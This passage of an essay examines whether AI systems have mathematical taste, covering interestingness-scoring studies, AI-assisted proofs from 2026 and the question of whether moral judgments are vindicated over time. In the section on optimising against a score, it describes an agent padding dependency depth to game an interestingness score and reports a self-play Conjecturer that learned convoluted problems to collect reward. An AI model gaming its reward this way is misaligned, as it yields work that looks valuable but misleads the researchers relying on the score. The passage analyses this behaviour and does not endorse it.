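The features did much worse on definitions. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones, and the features available beforehand identified them with an AUROC of only 0.609. The language model's AUROC was 0.549, while later use, which added nothing for theorems, reached 0.677. Gangloff also tried to predict which of the definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the most used two years later. Once the model had each definition's use in 2024, its other features didn't improve the predictions. This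 agrees with Tappenden's argument about the Legendre symbol, that the form of a definition doesn't show whether the concept is a good one.

The features also often failed to tell a good theorem from slight alterations of it. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, for example, implies that there are more than 1,000 primes and that infinitely many primes are greater than 50, but nobody would put either statement in a textbook in its place. Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 theorems, some more general, some weaker and some trivial, and kept those that software could prove. When the features were used to rank each theorem against its variants, the real theorem came first in 55 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for a random choice.

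Nearly all of this success came from a clue in the surrounding text. One feature measured how unexpected a statement was given the part of the file before it, which authors write to lead up to their chosen theorem. Without such clues, the features identified the real theorem in only 33 per cent of groups, about the same as the language model's 34 per cent. Even that small advantage may come from how the language model writes variants. Gangloff fitted the weights without any special cases, removed the features that revealed how a variant had been made, and then compared real theorems with special cases. The real theorem scored higher only 16 per cent of the time.

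This is a serious weakness for an agent that explores on its own. Choosing definitions and finding the right form of a theorem are a large part of the reworking that Tao says turns a solved problem into textbook mathematics.

### Selection and value

Gangloff wrote the study alone and used AI tools for parts of the coding and drafting, so other researchers should check it before relying on its smaller differences. The data are public. The language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, date from 2024, and newer models might do better. If they did, the gap between features and judges could widen on curated lists, but the labels would still mean the same thing.

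The larger problem is what the labels mean. Mathematicians may list a theorem because it is easy to teach, or name it because a famous person proved it. Gangloff argues that such distortions affect different labels in different ways, so a pattern common to all the labels is unlikely to come from any one distortion. But Gangloff counts fashion as part of interest rather than as a distortion, reasoning that people in a fashionable field really do value its results. That is reasonable for an agent that has to please today's mathematicians, but it means that even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether mathematicians were responding to something in the theorems or only imitating one another.

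Expert ratings could separate some of these reasons. In 2026 Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani published a survey of what experts find interesting in geometric theorems. Gangloff reports that it identified six qualities: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. The 15 features cover depth fairly directly but have little to do with beauty, and they don't record whether a theorem settled an old problem. Gangloff suggests asking experts to compare matched pairs of theorems, which would show whether they still preferred the famous one when its fame was hidden.

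### Optimising against the score

A score that ranks existing theorems well may stop working once a system tries to maximise it. The theorems in Mathlib got their long proofs and deep chains of dependencies because people were trying to prove something. An agent rewarded for these features could produce them without proving anything interesting.

For example, suppose the cube root of 2 were equal to a fraction a/b. Then a³ would equal 2b³, which is b³ + b³, and this contradicts Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is valid, and an agent could write it in Lean, since Claude has now formalised Fermat's Last Theorem there. The result would then have a greater dependency height than Fermat's Last Theorem, although it is a school exercise that can be proved in a few lines. An agent could do the same with any easy fact that follows from a deep one. Scoring only the shortest proof of each theorem would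 prevent this, but finding the shortest proof is usually impractical.

Nobody has reported running an agent against Gangloff's weights, but an experiment with a different score shows how quickly this can go wrong. Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). The Solver tried to prove theorems in Lean, and the Conjecturer made up practice problems to help the Solver with 3,323 harder ones. The Conjecturer got no reward for problems the Solver never solved or for the easiest 30 per cent. For the rest, the reward was higher the less often the Solver succeeded, so a problem solved in one of eight attempts scored 7/8.

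Trained on this reward alone, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted statements. After nearly 200 rounds, more than 80 per cent of its problems had conclusions joined by "or", a far higher share than in the original set. These problems were difficult enough to earn a reward but didn't help the Solver with the theorems it was meant to learn.

Bailey and colleagues prevented this with a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each problem on its relevance to an unsolved theorem and its clarity. They multiplied the two scores, so a problem had to score well on both. The proportion of "or" conclusions then stayed near its original level. After 200 rounds, the Solver had proved more of the theorems than a model almost a hundred times its size proved with four attempts at each.

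The Guide's standards came from Bailey and colleagues, who read the problems generated in a long trial run, noticed what was wrong with them and then wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark such problems down. The Guide's task was also easier than judging interestingness, because it could compare each problem with a particular theorem that the Solver was trying to prove, whereas an agent exploring without a goal has no such theorem to use.

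Existing judges also seem to be less accurate on machine-made material. Mishra and colleagues had three language models write 90 competition problems, removed the faulty ones, and asked 30 people to rate the rest without telling them where the problems came from. People found many of them interesting. But the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs, which could have arisen by chance, and models that had matched human taste on the original problems did no better than the others. A research group that used such a judge to steer an agent would therefore need to keep asking mathematicians about the agent's own theorems and retrain the judge on their answers.

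## Does proving hard theorems require good mathematical judgment?

If an AI system learned to tell interesting statements from boring ones by learning to prove things, it might not need a separate judge of interestingness. In the abstract of his talk for the Fields Institute, Gowers argues that a program without this ability will be extremely limited in what it can prove. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether he is right.

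### Why a prover might need taste

A long proof passes through many intermediate statements that the theorem doesn't mention. Anyone looking for the proof has to guess which ones will help, and useless truths vastly outnumber useful ones. If a proof takes 20 steps and 30 moves look possible at each step, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences to try, and a computer a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further in the same time. But a prover that picks out the two most promising moves at each step has only about a million sequences to try.

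Gowers thinks that how interesting a statement is depends on how it fits together with other statements. If he is right, the skill of recognizing which statements will help with a proof resembles ordinary mathematical taste, because a statement that connects many others is more likely both to be useful in a proof and to interest mathematicians.

However, a statement can be worth proving only because it helps prove one theorem. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies the primes on a finite list and adds 1. It uses the fact that the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, which nobody would study for its own sake. A prover could therefore be excellent at choosing the steps of a proof but poor at judging which theorems are worth proving.

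### How a prover might manage without it

On the opposing view, a machine can make up for a lack of taste with search and computing power, as long as people tell it what to prove. The draughts proof is an extreme case, since the computers worked through positions without judging which were interesting. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, describes another substitute for taste. He thinks many unknown results would follow from combining ideas already in print, and he calls these results the Overhang. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, whereas a language model can learn from nearly all of them.

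An experiment from August 2026 seems to support this view. Anthropic asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Claude did not settle it, but obtained a new result about the proportion of zeros on that line as an "unintended byproduct." According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches, while the people involved offered little more than encouragement.

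But 650 is tiny compared with the number of sequences in the example above. A search that small can succeed only if many of the ideas are sensible, so this experiment also supports Gowers. Claude also volunteered to write up the by-product as a paper, which suggests some ability to recognise a worthwhile result. This one was easy to recognise, though, because number theorists have been trying to raise the proportion since the 1940s.

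### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a grid of whole-number points, every point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and we can shrink the grid to make that distance one unit. Larger grids allow distances that occur more often, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

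In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter proof, which its nine authors checked themselves, and their reflections. Sawin (2026) calculated how far the construction exceeds the conjectured bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. The exponent is about 1.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

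The construction draws on towers of number systems that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich studied in 1964. Bessis could count this as a result from the Overhang. But the model still had to select these towers from an enormous literature to answer a question stated only in terms of points and distances. This is the kind of choice Gowers has in mind.

About a week later, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used the technique to disprove another old conjecture. It said that in a large set of n numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs must be nearly as numerous as n². For example, adding pairs of numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives only 7 different sums, but multiplying them gives 9 products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 7 products and 10 sums. Erdős and Szemerédi had posed the problem decades earlier, so the disproof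 is good evidence that the OpenAI proof was fruitful.

It is much weaker evidence that the model had good taste, because people saw what else the technique could do. Two of them had already helped to digest the original proof. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 Pro later disproved the conjecture by itself. But a person had given the agent the question, and the first disproof had been public since May.

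### Seven hundred results at once

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts is a larger-scale test of mathematical taste. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706, but there is little evidence yet of how many of them other people will use.

At least one later paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), built on the release and cites two of OpenAI's preprints. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of some line with real part less than 1. One of the preprints puts that line at 7/8. The later paper has a weaker bound, 599/600, so its interest lies in its method. Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis then superseded both results, because it rules out every zero with real part greater than 1/2.

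One follow-up doesn't show that the release was well chosen. If 700 results solve problems that people had already asked about, mathematicians will probably use some of them, no matter who or what selected them. To assess the model's judgment, we would need to know who chose the problems, how many the model tried, and how often mathematicians use its results compared with similar results by people.

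### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge worked on his proof from 6 October to 16 November and announced it on 20 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his account, he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. If each solution counts as a zero ten times, as 2 does for (x − 2)¹⁰, there can be at most 100 solutions.

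Being zero "ten times over" has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain's length should grow like √X for a sum over primes up to X. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. In the simplest case, a multiple of 1,000 cannot lie between 1 and 999.

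Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the general direction, while Claude supplied many of the steps, including at least one that astonished him. The evidence for this is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Claude failed in August with only encouragement and succeeded in November with an expert directing it. The direction may have made the difference, but Alpöge also used an internal version of Claude that may have been more capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much his direction mattered.

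We don't have to take his word that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the day after the announcement, reports that dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. These checkers are written in different programming languages, and the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

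On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check. The original was more than 200 times as long, and Alpöge has acknowledged that it contained many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The waste is smaller than the line counts suggest, since a more readable edition of the short proof has about 300,000 lines. Still, a prover with a good overall strategy evidently doesn't need a sense of economy to prove a very hard theorem.

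Nobody fully understood the proof by early December. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but doesn't prove any of them outright. Holtz's six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), derives the hypothesis from a bound on a weighted sum over certain primes, averaged at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but doesn't prove the bound. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her write the note. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

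There are early signs that the method may be fruitful. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to further zeta functions, though Root.cz reports that the extension relies on three outside assumptions that still need checking against the literature. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is correct too, comparing it with the AI proof would show whether they rely on the same ideas.

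### Judging steps and judging questions

The 2026 proofs support Gowers's view about the choice of steps. Computing power and wide reading clearly helped, but neither explains how a system finds the right tool among millions of possibilities. The simplest explanation is that the systems have become good at recognizing promising steps.

The same proofs are much weaker evidence of an ability to judge which questions matter. Erdős and Riemann had posed their problems long before, and generations of mathematicians had decided that the answers would matter. Even the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in July began with a suggestion from the mathematician Akhil Mathew, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

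Skill at choosing proof steps might not carry over to choosing questions. A step succeeds if it leads to a proof, which a checker can confirm, so a system can learn from its successes and failures. No comparable check exists for whether a question is worth asking. Gowers could reply that a system trained on enough problems would come to prefer statements that help with many of them, and that such a preference is already close to taste. But Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer learned to write convoluted problems, which is a reason not to assume that training would produce this preference.

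### Will machines build theories?

Mathematicians also disagree about whether AI will invent new concepts. Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman both won Fields Medals in July 2026. Deng told reporters that he expected people to supply new theories, ideas and frameworks while AI handled some of the technical details. Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that people had made similar predictions before, first that language models would never do mathematics, and then that the models might win contests but would never do research.

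Deng added that mathematicians will redefine "technical details" as AI improves, which makes his forecast hard to refute. Tsimerman is right that such predictions have a poor record, but most earlier ones were about tasks with checkable answers. It is much harder to check whether a new definition is good.

The Riemann proof doesn't settle the dispute. In March, Tao said that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, so the proof looks more like a new connection. But much of the proof is still unexplained, so it may also contain new concepts that nobody has recognised.

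Evidence from earlier in the year was less encouraging. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten research-level questions as a test called First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, estimated that AI systems had together solved six to eight of them. He observed that the mathematicians often developed useful new objects and terminology in their solutions, while the models usually "just plow ahead". Models have improved since then, but Alpöge's original 17 million lines of code contained no comments explaining what any of it was for.

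Bessis considers concepts the main product of mathematics. He values a definition he invented more than the well-known conjecture he solved with it, although the proof made his reputation. People could seldom prove a major conjecture without inventing a new concept, so mathematicians could reward the theorem as evidence of the concept. Bessis warned that AI could break this link, and imagined a laboratory producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao has a similar worry about using solved problems as a proxy. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) that AI has "dethroned" human mathematicians as theorem-provers. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that AI can replace them as inventors of concepts.

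In people, proving hard theorems is linked to finding good concepts partly because human memory is limited, as Venkatesh emphasised. Alpöge's original archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and a system that can work on that scale has less need for concepts that shorten arguments. A hard proof is therefore weaker evidence of conceptual taste in a machine than in a person. Better evidence would be a definition that an AI system introduced and mathematicians then adopted to solve other problems.

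## Can moral judgments be vindicated by what comes later?

When mathematicians adopt a new definition and solve old problems with it, they learn that it was a good one. Some moral judgments also look much better now than when people first made them. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers, arguing that keeping slaves broke the Golden Rule. The Quakers' yearly meeting declined to act, and people forgot the petition until it resurfaced in 1844. Slavery is now illegal in every country.

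The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws by whether they increased happiness and reduced suffering, was also ahead of his time. In a 1789 book he wrote that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. He hoped the law would one day protect animals, and in 1822 Parliament passed an act against cruelty to cattle and horses. In about 1785 he also wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a hanging offence in England. He never published the essay, which appeared in 1978, eleven years after England and Wales had legalised sex in private between men aged 21 or over.

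### Agreement and factual error

Later events seem to have vindicated these judgments, but it isn't obvious which events did so. Most people now agree with the Germantown Quakers, but that agreement alone is weak evidence, because people might have approved of whichever side won. If slaveholders had won every war and election since 1688, their descendants would have learned as children that slavery was natural, and would believe that later events had proved the Quakers wrong.

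Bentham's essay on homosexuality partly avoids this problem. Hardly anyone had read it, so the reformers of the 1960s were not imitating it. But they had grown up with liberal ideas that Bentham and his followers had helped to spread, so they didn't reach his conclusion entirely independently.

Evidence that a moral judgment's opponents had their facts wrong is stronger. Bentham's opponents claimed that sex between men made them weak, reduced the population and led men to neglect women. He replied that the Greeks and Romans had been formidable soldiers, and that anyone worried about the population should first punish monks, who have no children. Britain has admitted openly gay soldiers since 2000, and its army seems no weaker. People who condemned homosexuality only for such reasons would have to change their minds, but those who thought God forbade it would not. Similarly, the use of functions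 without slopes to describe Brownian motion would have given Hermite no reason to stop disliking them.

The case of animals is less settled. Some followers of Descartes denied that mammals feel pain, and biologists have since made that very hard to deny. Yet people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in crowded sheds. Bentham accepted eating meat if the killing was quick, but he objected to tormenting animals. Whether later generations have vindicated him depends on whether we judge them by what they say about cruelty or by the farming they pay for.

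These examples are also subject to survivorship bias. Bentham spent about twenty years promoting the panopticon, a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them, and few people now admire it. Supporters of eugenics in the early twentieth century were equally confident that later generations would thank them. The United States sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws they had championed.

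### Experiments in living

People can also live under a new rule and find out what it is like. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that there should be "different experiments of living", so that the worth of different ways of life could be "proved practically". He limited these experiments to those that don't injure others (passage reproduced in Lee, *Experiments in Living*).

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, turned this into a theory of how to test moral ideas. Her main example was Mill's own life, as Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father raised him on Bentham's theory, in which the good is pleasure and no kind of pleasure is higher than another. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realised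 he wouldn't, and became depressed. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Anderson treats the episode as evidence against Bentham's theory, because Mill had tried to live by it and failed.

Schliesser notes how personal this test is. Someone else might live happily by Bentham's theory, and Mill might have recovered for reasons unrelated to poetry. The test also applies only to ideas about what makes one's own life go well, not to questions about what people owe to others, such as whether they may own slaves.

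Anderson later turned to such questions. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' interview programme *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes her approach as modelling moral inquiry on science, with experiments in living and techniques for removing bias. She doubts that argument alone could have ended slavery. Slaveholders also accepted the Golden Rule but disputed how it applied to slaves, and they could quote the Bible in their favour. Many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racist assumptions.

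The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture in which Anderson discussed John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace" and had captained a slave ship. Newton was deeply religious but felt no guilt about the trade at the time, and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it. Anderson thinks powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right until others contest their claims. But she doesn't think social movements are always right or always succeed.

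### The "mighty experiment"

Britain's abolition of colonial slavery is one of Anderson's main examples. According to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*, the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called it a "mighty experiment" when he presented the bill to Parliament. From August 1834, most former slaves had to work as apprentices, usually for their old masters. Griffith-Hughes (2003) writes in *A Mighty Experiment* that apprenticeships in Jamaica were to last four to six years, depending on a person's occupation, and that the planters received about £6 million in compensation while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

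In Jamaica, apprentices who refused to work came before local magistrates, who were mostly planters and often had them flogged or put on a treadmill. An official inquiry in 1836 heard from apprentices such as James Williams and called the treadmill an instrument of torture. Apprenticeship ended early, on 1 August 1838. Abolitionists in Britain had campaigned against it, but *Jubilee's Experiment* gives much of the credit to the former slaves, who resisted their treatment and testified about it.

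Antigua had freed everyone at once in 1834, and King's Collections calls the decision a success. Comparing the islands isn't a clean experiment, because planters owned nearly all the land in Antigua and freed people had little choice except to work on the estates. In Jamaica, many moved to plots of their own, and sugar production fell sharply. Planters in the Caribbean brought in workers from India and China. History in Focus reports that abolition seemed to have disappointed everyone.

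The British government also had a stake in the result. *Emancipation to Indenture* argues that failure in the sugar colonies would have set back Britain's campaign against slavery elsewhere, and that imported labour helped to prevent it. If the government kept intervening to avoid failure, the result was a weak test.

People also disagreed about what would count as success. To planters and many white abolitionists, "free labour" meant working for wages on a sugar estate, so they saw a fall in sugar production as a failure. To freed people who had moved to their own land, freedom included being able to leave the estate. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that such disputes in Jamaica, Haiti and the United States helped to shape what people understood by freedom. She thinks that freed people gained more freedom by taking part in these disputes than white abolitionists would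 have given them on principle alone, and that their participation partly corrected racist beliefs.

The best evidence from this experiment is the testimony of people who had lived under both systems. Former slaves overwhelmingly preferred freedom, but many planters, who had also lived under both systems, preferred slavery. To give the former slaves' testimony more weight, we have to assume that their interests mattered at least as much as the planters' profits, which slaveholders denied. The testimony is still decisive against the common defence that slavery was good for the slaves, though it has less force against someone who openly didn't care whether it was.

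Mathematicians can try a bad idea and lose only some years of work, but moral and political experiments can injure people who never agreed to take part, as apprenticeship did. The Soviet Union's attempt to abolish private farming contributed to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. Mill's rule would exclude most experiments of this kind. Applied strictly, it might also exclude emancipation, which cost the planters money, unless losing a slave doesn't count as an injury. But refusing to experiment can also injure people, by keeping an unjust practice in place.

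### Hume's judges and the test of time

David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* offers another account of how time can confirm a judgment. Hume thought that beauty depends on the feelings of the person judging, but that some people judge better than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, someone finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

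In Hume's view, a good critic has this kind of delicacy, as well as good sense, practice, wide experience of comparable works and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is what such critics agree on. Since such critics are hard to identify, Hume also looks at which works last. Readers admired Homer in Athens and Rome, and still admired him in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion and personal rivalry can make a bad poet popular for a while, but those influences don't last that long.

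Hume used the key to show that the two men had tasted something really there. It is less clear what could confirm a judgment about poetry in the same way. Hume relied on general rules drawn from works people had long admired, but the judgment of any one period can be wrong. He thought ranking John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison was like calling a molehill as high as a mountain. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since found far more readers than Addison's essays.

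Hume treated morals somewhat differently. He excused ancient poets for describing princesses who fetched water, and even for their false religious beliefs. But he counted the cruelty of their heroes as a real fault in the poems, and he thought a reader who was confident of a moral standard was right not to relax it for any writer. In his view, then, the long survival of Homer's poems did not vindicate their morals.

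One could still ask what a panel of qualified judges would conclude about slavery. Hume himself would have seemed an excellent choice in 1757, but four years earlier he had added a footnote to another essay saying he suspected that black people were naturally inferior to white people. His own criteria rule out prejudiced judges, but most of his educated readers would not have recognised this as a prejudice. A panel can correct for a bias only if some of its members don't share it, which is a good reason to adopt Anderson's proposal and include the people the rule affects.

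### Does convergence show that liberal values are true?

Many societies have changed their moral views in the same direction, toward liberalism. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the best explanation is that these societies are discovering moral truths. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. As examples of the change, he cites the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, and the end of colonial empires. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer was writing.

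Huemer doesn't think chance could explain this, because the changes all fit one coherent view, have continued in one direction for centuries and have affected nearly every country. Natural selection is far too slow to explain them. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but that wouldn't explain why women got the vote.

In his account, some people at any time are slightly less biased than their neighbours and can see a little further, though no one needs to see the whole truth. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Once society had accepted Locke's view, it was easier for someone else to see that it should tolerate atheists too. Reformers tend to succeed because they have better arguments and are often influential writers or leaders.

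If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, then people will probably come to recognise its injustice and abolish it. This doesn't require injustice to act as a physical force. Huemer compares moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge. Numbers don't cause anything either, but people have reliable ways to learn about them.

The argument's main weakness is that these societies influenced one another, whereas Fedorov and Schoenflies worked independently on crystals. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the British movement to circumstances created by the American Revolution. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, people questioned slavery in many civilisations and slaves often rebelled, but a lasting campaign to abolish it started only once. Britain and other powers then spread abolition around the world.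 *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) adds that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all believed it could not be changed, and that nobody could have predicted how fast opinion would change.

Huemer could reply that a truth may be hard to see until people have taken several smaller steps towards it. But many societies had philosophers who reasoned carefully about justice, and they had more than two thousand years to take those steps.

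The change also has rival explanations. Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code*, reviewed in The New York Review of Books, attributes the fairly sudden end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and the Atlantic slave trade to new ideas of honour. The moral arguments against these practices were already familiar, so if Appiah is right, people may have abandoned the practices because they had become shameful.

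Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a broader explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people tend to exclude outsiders from moral concern when facing threats such as disease, violence or competition for food, and that more inclusive moralities can develop when life becomes safer. This would give a single explanation for why attitudes to slavery, torture and war changed together. Huemer considers a similar idea and objects that rich and secure aristocrats were among the worst oppressors. But aristocrats could be rich and still fear a revolt. Buchanan and Powell's account also predicts that moral progress can reverse if the threats return. They regard greater inclusion as progress, but the mechanism they describe would work the same way if there were no moral facts.

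Huemer also defines liberalism by values that most of his readers already hold. Any society can see past changes as movement towards its own values, because the values it rejects are the ones that lost. The trend looks less steady over other periods, since the Atlantic slave trade grew for most of three centuries before abolitionists stopped it. His observation that the changes fit together is harder to dismiss, but a common cause would explain that too.

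### Street's debunking argument

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street questions whether later generations are any better placed to recognise moral facts. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. Street asks moral realists how this influence relates to the moral facts they believe in.

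If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to the moral truth, our values could match that truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, and evolution has influenced those as well.

Realists can claim instead that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Pulling away from something hot by reflex helps a person whether or not they have any beliefs about heat. Similarly, feeling that they ought to return a favour helps people to cooperate whether or not they really ought to.

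Realists have several replies. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts fail. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) starts from a claim such as "pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad". If this is true, evolution led us towards the truth without having to detect it, because it made us value pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, our values are badly mistaken, and a realist should accept that. This shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it gives us no independent way to find out whether the claim is true.

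Huemer's reply is more relevant to slavery. We would expect evolution to produce loyalty to one's own group and hostility to outsiders, so the belief that everyone is equal seems to come from overcoming evolved biases. Street accepts that people can reflect on their natural tendencies and reject them. But people may have overcome these biases by extending other evolved tendencies, such as sympathy and a sense of fairness, to outsiders. Huemer is right that evolution alone doesn't explain the belief in equality, but he has not shown that moral facts do.

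### Gauguin's choice

In his 1976 paper "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams described a choice that only its outcome could justify. He imagined a painter, modeled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family for a Pacific island, hoping to become a great artist. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. Williams thought success might justify the choice, while failure as an artist would show that it had no justification. If an injury on the journey stopped him from painting, he would never find out whether his project could have justified leaving. Even if he succeeded, his family could have good reason to complain.

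In Williams's example, success is part of what justifies the choice, rather than evidence that it was justified all along. The delayed vindication of a judgment is different. If the Germantown Quakers were right, they were already right in 1688, and would have been right even if slavery had never ended. Later events could at most help others to see that they were right.

Success also changes the person who judges. The painter would look back as someone whose life is built around his art, so he could hardly wish that he had stayed at home. Similarly, members of a society that has reorganised itself around a new moral rule may be unable to regret the change, even if they would have rejected it beforehand. Their lack of regret is therefore poor evidence that the change was right.

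### Vindication without moral facts

Galois and Grassmann solved problems that others had posed long before. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher describes moral progress similarly. He thinks people invented ethics to deal with conflicts that arise when they fail to respond to one another's needs, and that a moral change is progress if it solves such problems better. On his view, progress doesn't depend on discovering moral facts that already existed.

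Slavery fits this account well. Slaves had been escaping and rebelling for centuries before philosophers took up their cause, so abolitionists didn't invent the problem. But planters also complained about losing their property, and someone had to decide which complaints deserved a solution. A mathematician who claims to have solved an old problem can offer a proof that the other side has to accept. Neither Kitcher nor Anderson can offer anything as decisive, though both would answer that a decision is more trustworthy if everyone affected can take part and knows the facts.

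Anti-realists can also say that people are mistaken about morality. Street describes a view on which a judgment is true for a person if that person would hold it after full reflection. On this view, Newton could have been wrong about the slave trade while he was a captain, if his own religious commitments already gave him reason to condemn it. His later horror would then vindicate the abolitionists by standards he already held. An anti-realist who thinks moral claims express attitudes can call a change in moral views an improvement because it came from better information and wider sympathy, meaning that we should trust changes that come about in this way. Those who think all moral claims are false can't say that slavery's opponents were right, but they can say that its defenders were wrong about the facts.

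These kinds of vindication have a limit. A slaveholder could have all the facts, make no mistakes in reasoning, and still care only about his own profit. On the view Street describes, his own values may give him no reason to free anyone. A realist can still say that he is wrong, but has no test that would show it.

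## Is mathematical taste a better precedent for moral insight than proof?

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but people or software could check those proofs. Moral judgments have no such check, and neither do judgments about which theorems are worth proving. An AI that could tell which theorems were worth proving might therefore give us more reason to expect that AI will also work out what is right and wrong.

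### The argument and its premises

The case for preferring taste as a precedent has four premises:

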